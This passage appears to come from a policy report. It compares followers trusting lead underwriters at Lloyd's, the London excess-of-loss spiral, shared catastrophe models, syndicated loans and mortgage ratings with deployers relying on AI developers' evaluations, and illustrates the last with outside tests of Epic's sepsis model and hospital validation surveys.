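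Many interviewees thought that having each insurer repeat the same work added nothing. They may be right about sanctions checks, since ten insurers checking a name against the same list will mostly get the same answer. The argument is much weaker for pricing, because ten underwriters might price the same risk differently.

### One judgement on claims

Followers leave most claims decisions to the lead, who decides for every syndicate on the slip. Lloyd's has had a streamlined system for this since 1998. In its current guidance, Lloyd's (2023) explains that a customer should benefit from the market's breadth of expertise when buying a policy but have a single decision-maker when claiming on it.

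The lead must get a second opinion from another syndicate if the claim on Lloyd's insurers is likely to reach £2 million for a policyholder's own losses, £1 million for liability to others, or £5 million for some kinds of reinsurance. A $20 million claim like the one for the Californian well would easily qualify. Disputes that may go to court also need a second opinion, whatever their size. The two syndicates must then agree on a decision, but if both conclude that a second opinion would add nothing, the lead decides alone.

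The other followers have the right to certain information, including the recommended reserves and news of any legal proceedings. The lead also needs their agreement to make a payment that the policy doesn't require, or to cancel the policy in a way its terms don't allow. Followers who object to how the lead is handling a claim can demand a meeting if together they hold at least half of the Lloyd's share. On the '77 Cover, syndicate 535 had 50%, so all four followers would have had to ask together.

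Lloyd's Claims Lead Arrangements require the lead to act in the interests of all the syndicates it represents and to show the care of a reasonably competent managing agent (the kind of firm that runs a syndicate). If it can't, for example because of a conflict of interest, the next syndicate takes over. Since 2024, the lead's total liability to followers has been limited to £5 million for any one claim and £10 million a year, except where the law forbids such a limit or negligence causes death or injury. Followers that lost £20 million through a careless settlement could therefore recover at most a quarter of it from the lead. Before starting arbitration, they would have to try talks between senior staff, then talks between board members, then mediation.

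### When the lead is deceived or careless

The law is less clear about what happens before the policy begins. Suppose a broker tells the lead that a warehouse has sprinklers when it has none, then shows the followers a slip the lead has signed, without mentioning sprinklers. Each insurer makes its own contract with the customer. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business buying cover must present the risk fairly, and an insurer has a remedy only if it would otherwise have refused the risk or asked for different terms. If the mistake was honest, an insurer that would have charged double the premium pays half the claim. If the customer lied, the insurer can treat the contract as void and keep the premium.

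The lead was plainly misled, but the followers never heard the false statement. In *Barber v Fletcher* (1779), Lord Mansfield said that a representation to the first underwriter extended to the others, but later judges doubted the rule, and a follower would be unwise to depend on it. The customer also had to disclose important facts to the follower, and the missing sprinklers may be one of them. The follower can also argue that the broker should have revealed that the lead had signed on false information. A follower that relied entirely on the lead may find it easier to show that the broker's silence affected its decision, since it can say it would never have signed without the lead's signature.

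A consortium is simpler because the lead decides on the members' behalf, so a false statement to the lead is in effect a false statement to all of them. But if the broker tells the lead the truth and the lead ignores it, the members will struggle to argue that they weren't told, because the Act treats what an insurer's agent knew when making the decision as known to the insurer.

Followers might instead complain about the lead. A consortium lead provides a service for a fee, so it normally owes reasonable care unless the contract says otherwise. On an ordinary slip, the lead usually acts for itself and charges the followers nothing, and the followers are professionals who are free to refuse. A court would therefore probably need some sign that the lead had accepted responsibility for their decisions before making it pay for a bad price. Some leads told Oxbow that if they charged followers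 on ordinary slips, they might become liable for the quality of their own underwriting and pricing, and nearly all the insurers interviewed opposed such fees.

English courts have been reluctant to hold those who publish an assessment liable to everyone who relies on it. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had used the audited accounts to decide whether to buy shares. An AI developer that publishes a system card looks more like those auditors than the lead of a consortium. A deployer that buys directly from the developer may have rights under its contract or the law of misrepresentation, but one that gets the model inside another company's product may have no claim against the developer.

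## Loss and price records: what mispricing can be traced to shared judgement

If followers lose money by trusting leads, the losses should appear in their results. But Gesmann and Moore point out in *To lead, or to follow* that no public database records who leads and who follows at Lloyd's. Some people interviewed for the Lloyd's Market Association asked how anyone would measure a lead's performance.

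Even with a complete list, comparing leads' results with followers' would not show whether following a lead results in bad prices, because on any one slip they all have the same ratio of claims to premiums, however bad the price was. Suppose a lead takes 50% of a risk and a follower takes 10%, the total premium is £1 million and the claim is £2 million. The lead receives £500,000 and pays £1 million, while the follower receives £100,000 and pays £200,000, so each pays out twice what it received. A better test would compare risks that followers accepted on a lead's terms with similar risks that several insurers priced separately.

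The alternative is to look at markets where prices turned out to be badly wrong and ask why. Blaming a large loss on shared judgement requires showing that the price was wrong given what people could have known at the time, that they took it, or the assessment behind it, from a common source, and that they would probably have done better judging for themselves. The last condition is hard to establish because it concerns something that didn't happen.

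### What follow-only insurers have earned

A few insurers at Lloyd's only follow, and they publish their results. One is Beazley's syndicate 5623, which began by taking shares of business that brokers had bundled together. Another is Ki, which uses an algorithm to decide what to follow. The table shows their combined ratios, which are claims and expenses as a percentage of premiums. A ratio below 100% means a profit before investment income.

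| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syndicate 5623 | 106% | 98% | 85% | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| Ki | – | – | 97% | 90% | 98% | 96% |

The syndicate's figures come from Insurance Insider ILS's *Beazley Smart Tracker moves into profit as demand oversubscribed*, Beazley's *Syndicate 5623 Annual report 2023* and Beazley's *Syndicate 5623 at Lloyd's Annual Report and accounts 2025*. Ki's figures come from Ki (2024), which covers only its syndicate, and Ki (2026), which covers the company, so they aren't fully comparable. The 2025 figure would have been 91% without the cost of setting Ki up as a separate business. Ki's combined ratio improved to 88% in the first half of 2026, according to *Ki reports 22% rise in adjusted profit for H1'26 and improved CoR* (Mixides, 2026).

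Lloyd's reported combined ratios of about 92% for the whole market in 2022, 84% in 2023 and 87% in 2024. Ki did worse than the market in all three years, while syndicate 5623 did better in 2022 and worse in the next two. This is only weak evidence against following, because both were young businesses and insured a different mix of risks from the market.

It is also weak evidence for following. Prices on syndicate 5623's renewals rose by 5.5% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2023, and didn't fall until 2025, so most of its profitable years came when leads were charging more. Since 2024 it has followed Beazley's lead syndicates, according to Beazley's *Syndicate 5623 Annual report 2024*, and Beazley presumably knows more about them than an outside follower would. The syndicate spends very little on judgement of its own. In 2025 brokers' commission was 26% of its net premium, while costs directly related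 to underwriting, including underwriters' salaries, were 1.3%.

#### Following the best performers

Gesmann and Moore argue that a follower can do better than many leads by choosing carefully whom to follow. They ranked more than 40 listed insurance groups that trade at Lloyd's and found that strong and weak performers tended to stay that way over 15 years. They built an investment strategy that picked strong performers whose shares were cheap relative to book value. On past data, it earned more than an index of all the companies, with smaller swings.

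This is evidence about buying shares. A shareholder receives part of everything a company earns, including from its investments and its business outside Lloyd's, while a follower takes part of one risk at the lead's price. Gesmann and Moore also co-founded Insurance Capital Markets Research (ICMR), a firm that analyses insurers' performance, so they have an interest in persuading followers that such analysis pays.

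ICMR's work on syndicates is closer to the question. *Lloyd's syndicates relative performance consistency essential in follow-only strategies*, in The Insurer, reports that a property insurance syndicate in the top quarter by performance one year was more likely to be there the next year than in any other quarter. A follower that picks leads on their record should therefore do better than one that picks at random. But a good record doesn't guarantee good results later. *The best reinsurance underwriters to follow*, by Gesmann and Moore, reports that the most profitable reinsurance syndicate of the past eight years is not the one most likely to beat the market in future, according to their statistical model.

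Records are least useful for rare disasters. Suppose a lead badly underprices cover for a catastrophe that happens once in 25 years. There is a 72% chance that no such catastrophe will happen in an eight-year period, and until one does, the lead will collect premiums and pay few claims. It may look better than a careful competitor that has turned the business away. Many underwriters in the London reinsurance market of the mid-1980s were in this position.

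### The London excess-of-loss spiral

Excess-of-loss reinsurance covers the part of a loss above an agreed amount. Insurers usually buy it in layers. For example, one group of reinsurers might pay the part of a loss between $1 million and $1.5 million, and another the next half million. In the 1980s, London insurers and reinsurers sold a great deal of this cover to one another. A firm that had sold cover would also buy it, often from firms it was protecting, so a claim it had passed on could come back to it.

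Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the London Market* (1999) illustrates what this does to claims with an invented example. Two hundred London insurers each cover $6 million of an oil rig worth $1,200 million. Each keeps the first $1 million of its loss and buys reinsurance for the rest. A hundred outside reinsurers, who buy no cover in London, join the 200 in selling the lowest $1.5 million of reinsurance to each insurer. The 200 sell one another everything above that. Fifty of the insurers buy $5 million of reinsurance each, while the other 150 buy $10 million each because they expect claims on the reinsurance they have sold.

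| Insured loss | Total claims | Who pays the last part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | All 200 London insurers |
| $300 million | $600 million | The 100 outside reinsurers |
| $301 million | Just over $1,300 million | The 50 insurers with less cover |
| $550 million | $2,300 million | The 50 insurers with less cover |

Increasing the damage to the rig from $300 million to $301 million adds about $700 million of claims, because insurers claim for the same $1 million again and again. At $300 million, the outside reinsurers have paid everything they agreed to pay, and every London insurer has already borne the $1 million it meant to keep, so no London insurer has to keep any of the next million. Each passes its part on to the others, who pass it on again, until the 50 insurers with less cover have used all of it.

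The actual loss is still only $301 million, since most of the claims are the same money passing from one firm to another. But the spiral changes who pays. After a $550 million loss, the 150 insurers with more cover have lost $1 million each, as they intended. The other 50 have lost $6 million each, together more than half of the total.

The real spiral worked on a similar scale. An explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in July 1988 and killed 167 men. According to *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014), it led to 43,000 claims on 11,500 excess-of-loss policies. Those claims came to as much as $15 billion, more than ten times the insured loss. Of the 87 Lloyd's syndicates that did a substantial amount of excess-of-loss business, 14 bore the vast majority of the very large losses in 1988 and 1989.

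#### Why the upper layers were too cheap

Without a spiral, higher layers should cost less, because fewer losses are large enough to reach them. But in Bain's example, any loss that gets past the outside reinsurers goes through every layer up to $5 million. A reinsurer selling cover between $4.5 million and $5 million is as likely to pay as one selling cover between $1.5 million and $2 million, so it should charge about the same.

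London underwriters went on charging less for the higher layers. Rates of 2% were common for those layers, according to Bell's summary of the official inquiry that Sir David Walker led for Lloyd's in 1992. At that rate, a syndicate would earn £1 million for risking £50 million, and would break even, before expenses, if it had to pay in full once every 50 years. Underwriters at the time expected about five major catastrophes every 25 years. If each had used up the layer, the break-even rate would have been 20%. Not every catastrophe would have used up the layer, but with a spiral many more could than underwriters assumed.

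Mr Justice Phillips, who heard several of the investors' cases, concluded that the upper layers were "grossly underrated". By 1991 rates were up 1,000% on 1988. That rise exceeds the original underpricing, because many reinsurers had by then failed or withdrawn, and those that remained could charge more.

Bad luck made the losses much worse. An actuary whose figures Bain cites put the chance of a year worse than 1987 at 1 in 3, worse than 1988 at 1 in 20, worse than 1989 at 1 in 125 and worse than 1990 at 1 in 47. If the years are independent, about one four-year run in 800 should have a combined probability this low. But luck doesn't explain why underwriters charged less for some layers than for others that were about as likely to pay out.

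Some people in the market had seen the problem. A few large reinsurers refused on principle to reinsure other firms' excess-of-loss business. Richard Outhwaite, a leading underwriter, gave a talk about the spiral's dangers in April 1988, three months before Piper Alpha. An actuarial working party pointed out later that year that claims were going "right through" the layers. Others who saw the problem profited from it by selling cover on a low layer and buying it for less on a higher one, so that they kept the difference in price and bore almost none of the risk.

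Cheap reinsurance also drew in risk from elsewhere, as tends to happen when underwriters in a market underprice the same risks. Lloyd's bore 55% of the Piper Alpha loss, 31% of the losses from the European storms of 1987, and 36% of those from both Hurricane Hugo and the storms of 1990. An estimate from a few years earlier had put its likely share of the losses from a major American storm at about 15%. These were different kinds of disaster, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Bain thinks low prices attracted reinsurers from around the world.

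#### Why experience corrected the price so slowly

Underwriters should have learned from their losses that they were charging too little, as the syndicates in Olmez and colleagues' simulation did, but the spiral delayed those losses. Hurricane Alicia hit the United States in August 1983. A reinsurer outside the spiral knew about 82% of its eventual loss by the end of that year. For a leading reinsurer inside it, the known loss had grown tenfold by the end of 1984 and fortyfold by the end of 1987. For years, anyone who judged that reinsurer's prices by its claims would have thought them far more adequate than they were.

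Lloyd's supervisors also tracked the wrong number, the premium each syndicate collected, because they assumed that more premium meant more risk. When competition pushes prices down, a syndicate can take on more risk while collecting less premium, and so appear safer. Reinsurers had the same problem assessing one another, because the standard questionnaire they used to set prices also mainly covered premium income.

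#### How much of this was following?

In *Delusions of competence*, Pearson (2019) partly blames following, the practice of accepting the lead underwriter's rate. He argues that it reinforced herding, overconfidence and the wish not to stand out. This is a historian's interpretation, and he doesn't try to measure how much difference following made. In a later book chapter, *Liability Crisis, LMX Spiral and Collapse*, Pearson (2022) attributes the scandal to negligent or incompetent underwriting and reports that by 1991 some 20% of all members of Lloyd's had joined groups to sue over their losses.

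The structure of the market makes his argument plausible. According to figures Outhwaite gave the High Court, excess-of-loss business was the main activity of 118 of 347 syndicates and companies in 1989 and a sideline for another 194. John Emney, another specialist, estimated that about half a dozen syndicates and a similar number of companies led the non-marine part of the spiral market. A marine underwriter with a sideline in reinsuring other reinsurers would have had good reason to sign for a small share at whatever rate a specialist had set.

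But the evidence for other causes is stronger. Walker's committee found no fraud or conspiracy, and blamed poor underwriting and weak supervision. Bell's detailed summary of its report doesn't list following the lead as a cause. The committee pointed to fierce price competition, marine underwriters who had moved into a business they didn't understand, and brokers, who earned a 10% commission each time a risk was reinsured. Brokers also had influence over underwriters. Bain cites evidence that some underwriters felt they had to accept other firms' reinsurance to place their own.

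Underwriters also found it nearly impossible to see what they were insuring. A single contract might cover another reinsurer's whole business, including cover that it had sold to a third reinsurer, which might itself have insured the buyer. Even the leads couldn't trace this. In one of the court cases, a Mr Crane said that not even underwriters who specialised in the business fully understood the spiral. Angerstein's Baltic merchant, by contrast, deferred to people who did know more than he did about American voyages.

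Separate judgements would probably not have helped much if every underwriter had worked from the same questionnaire and the same rule that higher layers cost less. The underwriters would have arrived at similar prices without copying anyone. Separate judgements would have helped only if some underwriters had asked a different question, such as how much of the cover they were selling would come back to them.

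Circular reinsurance also removed the protection followers normally get from the lead's own stake. Many of these underwriters kept very little of the risk and reinsured the rest, so followers could no longer infer from a lead's signature that the lead was prepared to bear the loss. The available evidence strongly suggests that underwriters in the spiral shared the same mispricing, but only weakly that followers went wrong because they trusted a lead.

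Firms throughout the market accepted the same low prices, but a small minority suffered most of the damage because they had the largest unprotected exposures. The actuarial working party found that even reinsurers heavily exposed to catastrophes could survive if they had enough cover of their own. Limits on what an AI model may do can protect a deployer in the same way.

Deployers could create a similar spiral of safety assurances. A hospital might rely on a software supplier's statement that its product is safe, the supplier on a consultant's review, and the consultant on the developer's system card. The developer might then cite the hospital's trouble-free use as evidence of safety. The hospital would have four documents based on perhaps only one set of tests. Unlike the reinsurers, it could check by asking each party which tests that party had run itself.

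### Catastrophe models that many insurers share

Since the spiral, insurers have come to rely on computer models that estimate the damage from thousands of imaginary storms and earthquakes. A few vendors supply most of these models. *A simulation of the insurance industry* reproduces the results of surveys in which the Bermuda Monetary Authority, the island's financial regulator, asked insurers and reinsurers whose models they used.

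| Vendor models used | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| RMS only | 33% | 41% |
| AIR only | 6% | 19% |
| Two vendors | 39% | 41% |
| Three vendors | 21% | 0% |

The share of Bermuda firms with a single vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. These percentages fit 13 of 33 firms in 2011 and 22 of 37 in 2017, an increase of about nine firms. Bermuda is a major centre for catastrophe reinsurance, but its firms may not be typical of insurers elsewhere.

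Fewer firms used more than one vendor's model, but they did not all settle on the same vendor. The share of the firms using the RMS model, alone or with others, fell from 94% in 2011 to 81% in 2017 because more firms used only AIR. An error in the RMS model would therefore have affected a smaller share of firms, but more of those firms would have had no other vendor's model to compare it with. The chance that two randomly chosen firms both relied entirely on the same vendor rose from about 11% to 19%.

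An insurer can adjust a vendor model's output to fit its own claims, and two firms using the same model can still charge different prices. The survey records which models firms use, but not how closely their prices follow the models' output.

In 2011, RMS released version 11 of its American hurricane model, which changed, among other things, its assumptions about how quickly winds weaken inland. The revision raised estimated losses for many insurers within the same few months, although they covered the same buildings as before. These insurers had shared an error, because either the old version's estimates were too low for all of them or the new version's were too high.

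The revision is therefore good evidence that a common source can move many estimates together, but weak evidence of mispricing, because the true risk remained unknown and a change in an estimate doesn't necessarily lead to an equal change in price. The revision may even have improved the estimates. If the old model was too optimistic, the vendor corrected all its customers' estimates at once, which would have taken much longer if each customer had to find the error alone.

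The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, a group of academics and insurance staff, named the danger in *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* (2015), a white paper from the Oxford Martin School and the insurer Amlin. The paper defines systemic risk roughly as risk that comes from how the parts of a system interact, even if no part is faulty. For example, each insurer may have good reason to use the best-known model, but the market becomes more fragile because they all do.

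The white paper offers a scorecard for firms and regulators, which its foreword describes as more an indication of good practice than an exact measure. The paper is useful mainly because a wide range of people agreed that the problem exists. They included staff of RMS and AIR, which might have preferred to play it down, as well as brokers, a rating agency and the Bank of England. But their agreement that shared models could cause mispricing does not show that the models have done so.

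### When lenders can see how much the lead keeps

Bank loans offer better data, because lenders often record which bank led the loan and how much each bank took. In a syndicated loan, a lead bank examines the borrower, negotiates the terms and keeps part of the loan. Other banks take the rest and rely on the lead's initial checks and continued monitoring. A lead that keeps only a small part has less reason to check or monitor the borrower carefully.

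Sufi (2007), in *Information Asymmetry and Financing Arrangements*, studied such loans to American companies from 1992 to 2002. Lead banks kept a larger share and brought in fewer other lenders when the borrower needed closer investigation and monitoring. In these cases, the other lenders also tended to be nearer to the borrower or to have lent to it before, so they had some knowledge of their own. A lead bank's good reputation reduced the need for these precautions but didn't remove it.

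Ivashina (2009), in *Asymmetric Information Effects on Loan Spreads*, measured what this reliance costs. The share of a loan that the lead bank keeps affects the interest rate in two opposing ways. If the lead keeps more, the other banks trust it more and accept a lower rate, but the lead has more money tied up in one borrower and wants a higher one. To separate the two effects, Ivashina used changes in the riskiness of the lead's other loans, which affect how much of a new loan it wants to keep. She found that the other banks' disadvantage in information accounted for about 4% of the total cost of credit, or around £40,000 on a loan that costs the borrower £1 million in interest and fees.

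These studies are about loan terms and don't show that the loans were mispriced. If anything, they are evidence that reliance need not cause mispricing. The participating banks knew they were depending on another bank, could see how much it stood to lose, and charged for the risk. Reinsurers in the London spiral often couldn't see where a risk would end up, so they couldn't adjust their prices in the same way.

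The lenders' reasoning implies that a deployer relying on the seller's own evaluation of an AI model should ask for something in return, such as a lower price, a promise to share losses, or access to more of the evidence. A small firm buying a standard product has little power to insist on any of these. But it can start by using the model for work whose results it can judge itself, much as the banks lent to borrowers they already knew.

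### Mortgage securities and the top credit rating

The American mortgage crisis provides the most direct comparison between investors who relied on a shared judgement and investors who added one of their own. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold securities that paid out from the pool. Each pool had several classes of security, or tranches. If borrowers defaulted, the lowest tranche lost money first and the highest lost money last. A handful of agencies rated the tranches and gave most of the securities, by value, the top rating of triple-A. The working party on insurance models sees a parallel with its own industry, and says almost everyone in the mortgage business used more or less the same models because the agencies had "institutionalised" them.

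Adelino (2009), in *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?*, tested whether investors in mortgage securities issued in the years before the crisis made their own assessment of risk as well as looking at the rating. If they did, they would have demanded a higher yield from the riskier of two securities with the same rating. Otherwise, yields should have revealed nothing about risk beyond what the rating showed. Adelino compared the securities' yields at issue with how they later performed.

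Among securities with the same rating below triple-A, those with higher initial yields were more likely to be downgraded and to default. For triple-A securities, the initial yield didn't predict later performance. Buyers of the lower-rated securities had evidently noticed something that the agencies had missed or left out, whereas the price of triple-A securities reflected little beyond the rating.

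This case comes closer than the others to showing that reliance caused mispricing, because both groups of investors bought in the same market, at the same time, with ratings from the same agencies. The investors who looked beyond the ratings also show that useful information beyond them was available.

The comparison still has weaknesses. A triple-A tranche loses money only if a great many borrowers default together, which is harder to foresee than a moderate number of defaults, so its buyers might have looked just as hard and found nothing. Some buyers also wanted the rating because regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and such buyers might accept a low yield despite private doubts. Finally, yields on triple-A securities differed little from one another, which makes any information in them harder to detect.

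The most likely explanation is that the buyers had little reason to check the ratings. An investor who holds the first tranche to lose money will suffer from even a small mistake in the rating, so research is worthwhile. An investor who has been told that a loss is almost impossible will see little point in paying for it. The same reasoning applies to system cards. Deployers have less reason to run their own tests when a card reports very low risk than when it reports serious weaknesses, so a mistake in the reassuring card is likely to go unnoticed for longer.

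The rating agencies also resembled AI developers more closely than lead underwriters do. The banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies didn't bear the losses if the ratings were wrong. But investors in mortgage securities could at least look at yields, which could show that some buyers were more worried than others. Deployers who doubt a model usually restrict it or choose another one, and the next customer can't learn why from the model's price.

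## Deployers in practice: who tests a bought-in AI system before using it

American hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how deployers treat AI they have bought. They get prediction software from a few companies, they know what later happened to each patient, and some employ researchers who can compare the predictions with the outcomes. The best-known case is a warning system for sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, and early treatment can save lives.

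### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that reads those records every 15 minutes and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. If the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Epic had tested the model at three sites and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

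Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Choosing 18% of stays at random would have found about 18% of the cases, so the model, which found 33%, did better than chance but not very well. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

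Even that overstates how much the alerts could help, because a warning is most useful for patients who have not received antibiotics in time. Only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged were in that group, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

#### Why the developer's figure was higher

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could get credit for detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis and left out scores from after a doctor had acted.

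In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its timing differently. Three years later, in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), his colleagues suspected that some of the model's data reflects doctors' own suspicions of sepsis, and that the model gets no more out of the records than doctors do.

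So Epic may have calculated its figure correctly, but the figure did not show whether the model would detect sepsis before staff did, which is what a hospital would want to know. A hospital could have discovered this by reading Epic's definition of sepsis. Repeating Epic's test with the same definition would probably have given another reassuring result.

#### How widely hospitals shared the error

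Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the original sepsis model, covering 11 sites. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and every site scored below Epic's range.

The sites still differed a great deal. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine of them, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of encounters, had the two lowest figures. One hospital had therefore installed a model that did little better than chance, while another had a mediocre but possibly useful one, although Epic's published figure was the same for both.

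Some hospitals may have got the performance Epic described. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original model in the background at four health systems and found that its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. They used a newer definition of sepsis and excluded some early cases, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they make it hard to argue that Epic's figure was wrong for every hospital. Epic's figure was too high at most of the places where outsiders checked, by amounts that varied widely.

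This is a common-source error in the sense that one company's choice of definition affected the figure every customer saw. The case doesn't show how many customers relied on that figure. Some hospitals may have run their own trial, found modest accuracy and decided it was better than having no warning. The studies also don't show how many patients were worse off, because they measured the model's accuracy and not its effect on deaths. A missed case does extra harm only if staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance, or if the hospital has dropped some other check.

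Epic's figures for its other models were sometimes close to what outsiders found. Patel and colleagues compared five of them.

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
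| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The end-of-life comparison is partly unfair to Epic, since two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients. The third, of more than 200,000 older people, found 0.82. Still, all five outside figures are lower than Epic's. This pattern could arise even if a developer isn't trying to flatter its product, because models tend to do worse on patients unlike those they were trained on. A hospital that can't run its own test should therefore expect somewhat worse performance than the developer reports, but it can't tell whether the shortfall will be 0.01 or 0.2.

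#### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. So the study can't have prompted the revision, though it may have influenced it. Epic adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. In company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, it also recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before using it on patients.

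The new version did much better. Across 227,091 hospital encounters at the same four health systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues found that it beat the old version at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. All four systems had tuned the new version to their own patients first, so the result doesn't show how well it works without tuning.

Hospitals still had a lot to find out for themselves, despite good agreement on the AUROC. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare could use 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught less than 60% of its cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, depending on the site.

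The model also cannot reliably score a patient in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model could give a usable score, and the study left them out. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 42% of all cases.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much the result depends on the testing method. They tested the new version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The usual method takes the highest score from each stay, using only the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it and the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then went through each stay hour by hour, checking whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight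 hours, and the AUROC was 0.62.

By the usual method, there were six false alerts for every true one. By the hourly method, there were 24, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They don't consider either method the only right one. But a hospital that had planned its staffing around the more favourable result would have been badly unprepared, even though that result was accurate for what it measured.

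#### How slowly the correction spread

Hospitals have been slow to replace the original model. By August 2025, three years after the new version came out, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. One reason may be the work needed to tune a new model to local patients and choose a threshold. Some of those organisations may also have had good results from the original.

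The outside tests have come from few places. University of Michigan researchers took part in the 2021 study, the 2024 study, the nine-hospital study and the 2026 study of the new version. Hundreds of hospitals now know about the original model's weaknesses largely because a few teaching hospitals tested it. Their results are far better than having only the developer's figure, but most hospitals are still relying on tests of patients at other hospitals, and smaller hospitals may differ from teaching hospitals in ways that affect the model.

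### Which hospitals test on their own patients

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals each year about their information technology. In recent surveys, it asked what share of their predictive models they had evaluated on their own data. The percentages below the first row include only hospitals that use predictive models.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive models in their records system | 66% | 71% |
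| Checked accuracy of at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Checked accuracy of most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Checked at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Checked most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |

In 2024, 80% of the hospitals with predictive models had at least one from the company that supplied their records system. About half had models from another company, and half had built some themselves.

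The best-known analysis of hospitals' testing, by Paige Nong and her colleagues, appeared in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those hospitals had tested the models on their own data for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. These figures are close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that had checked most or all of their models, so both sets probably measure the same thing. Comparing Nong's 61% with the 82% for 2024 would suggest a rise of 21 percentage points in a year, but the like-for-like rise was about eight.

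In 2024 about 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, which leaves only about 3% who said it had evaluated none. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, so a "don't know" is a bad sign, although another department may have done the evaluation.

#### Who does not check

The gaps between types of hospital are wide. These 2024 figures again count hospitals that had checked most or all of their models.

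| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a group | 76% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Uses the largest records vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another records vendor | 52% | 45% |

Among independent hospitals, the share that had checked accuracy fell slightly from 44% in 2023, while among hospitals in groups it rose from 66% to 76%. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 survey used predictive models, so the small fall may be chance, but independent hospitals clearly aren't catching up.

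Money and skill explain much of this. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had developed their own models. Hospitals that can build a model usually have the skill to test one. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team also suggested that hospitals may underestimate the possible harm, see no financial reward for testing, or think nobody requires it.

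Customers of the largest vendor check more than others, though they might be expected to trust a dominant supplier. This may be because more of them build models themselves. Of those using predictive models, 56% have also built some of their own, compared with 38% of other vendors' customers. They may also be larger and richer. We can't tell from the survey whether they test the vendor's models as carefully as their own.

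The figures for groups probably overstate the number of separate tests. If a group of 20 hospitals evaluates a model once, on patients from all of them, each can truthfully report a local evaluation. This may be a sensible way to share the cost, and it partly solves the problem of each deployer waiting for another to pay. But a mistake in the group's test will affect all 20, and an average over the group can hide poor performance at one hospital.

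The survey also did not record what an evaluation involved. A hospital would count as having evaluated a model whether it followed thousands of patients, as the Michigan researchers did, or looked at a report from the vendor's software based on the hospital's own data. The survey had no question about whether the hospital would have dropped a model that did badly.

### What banks report about their suppliers

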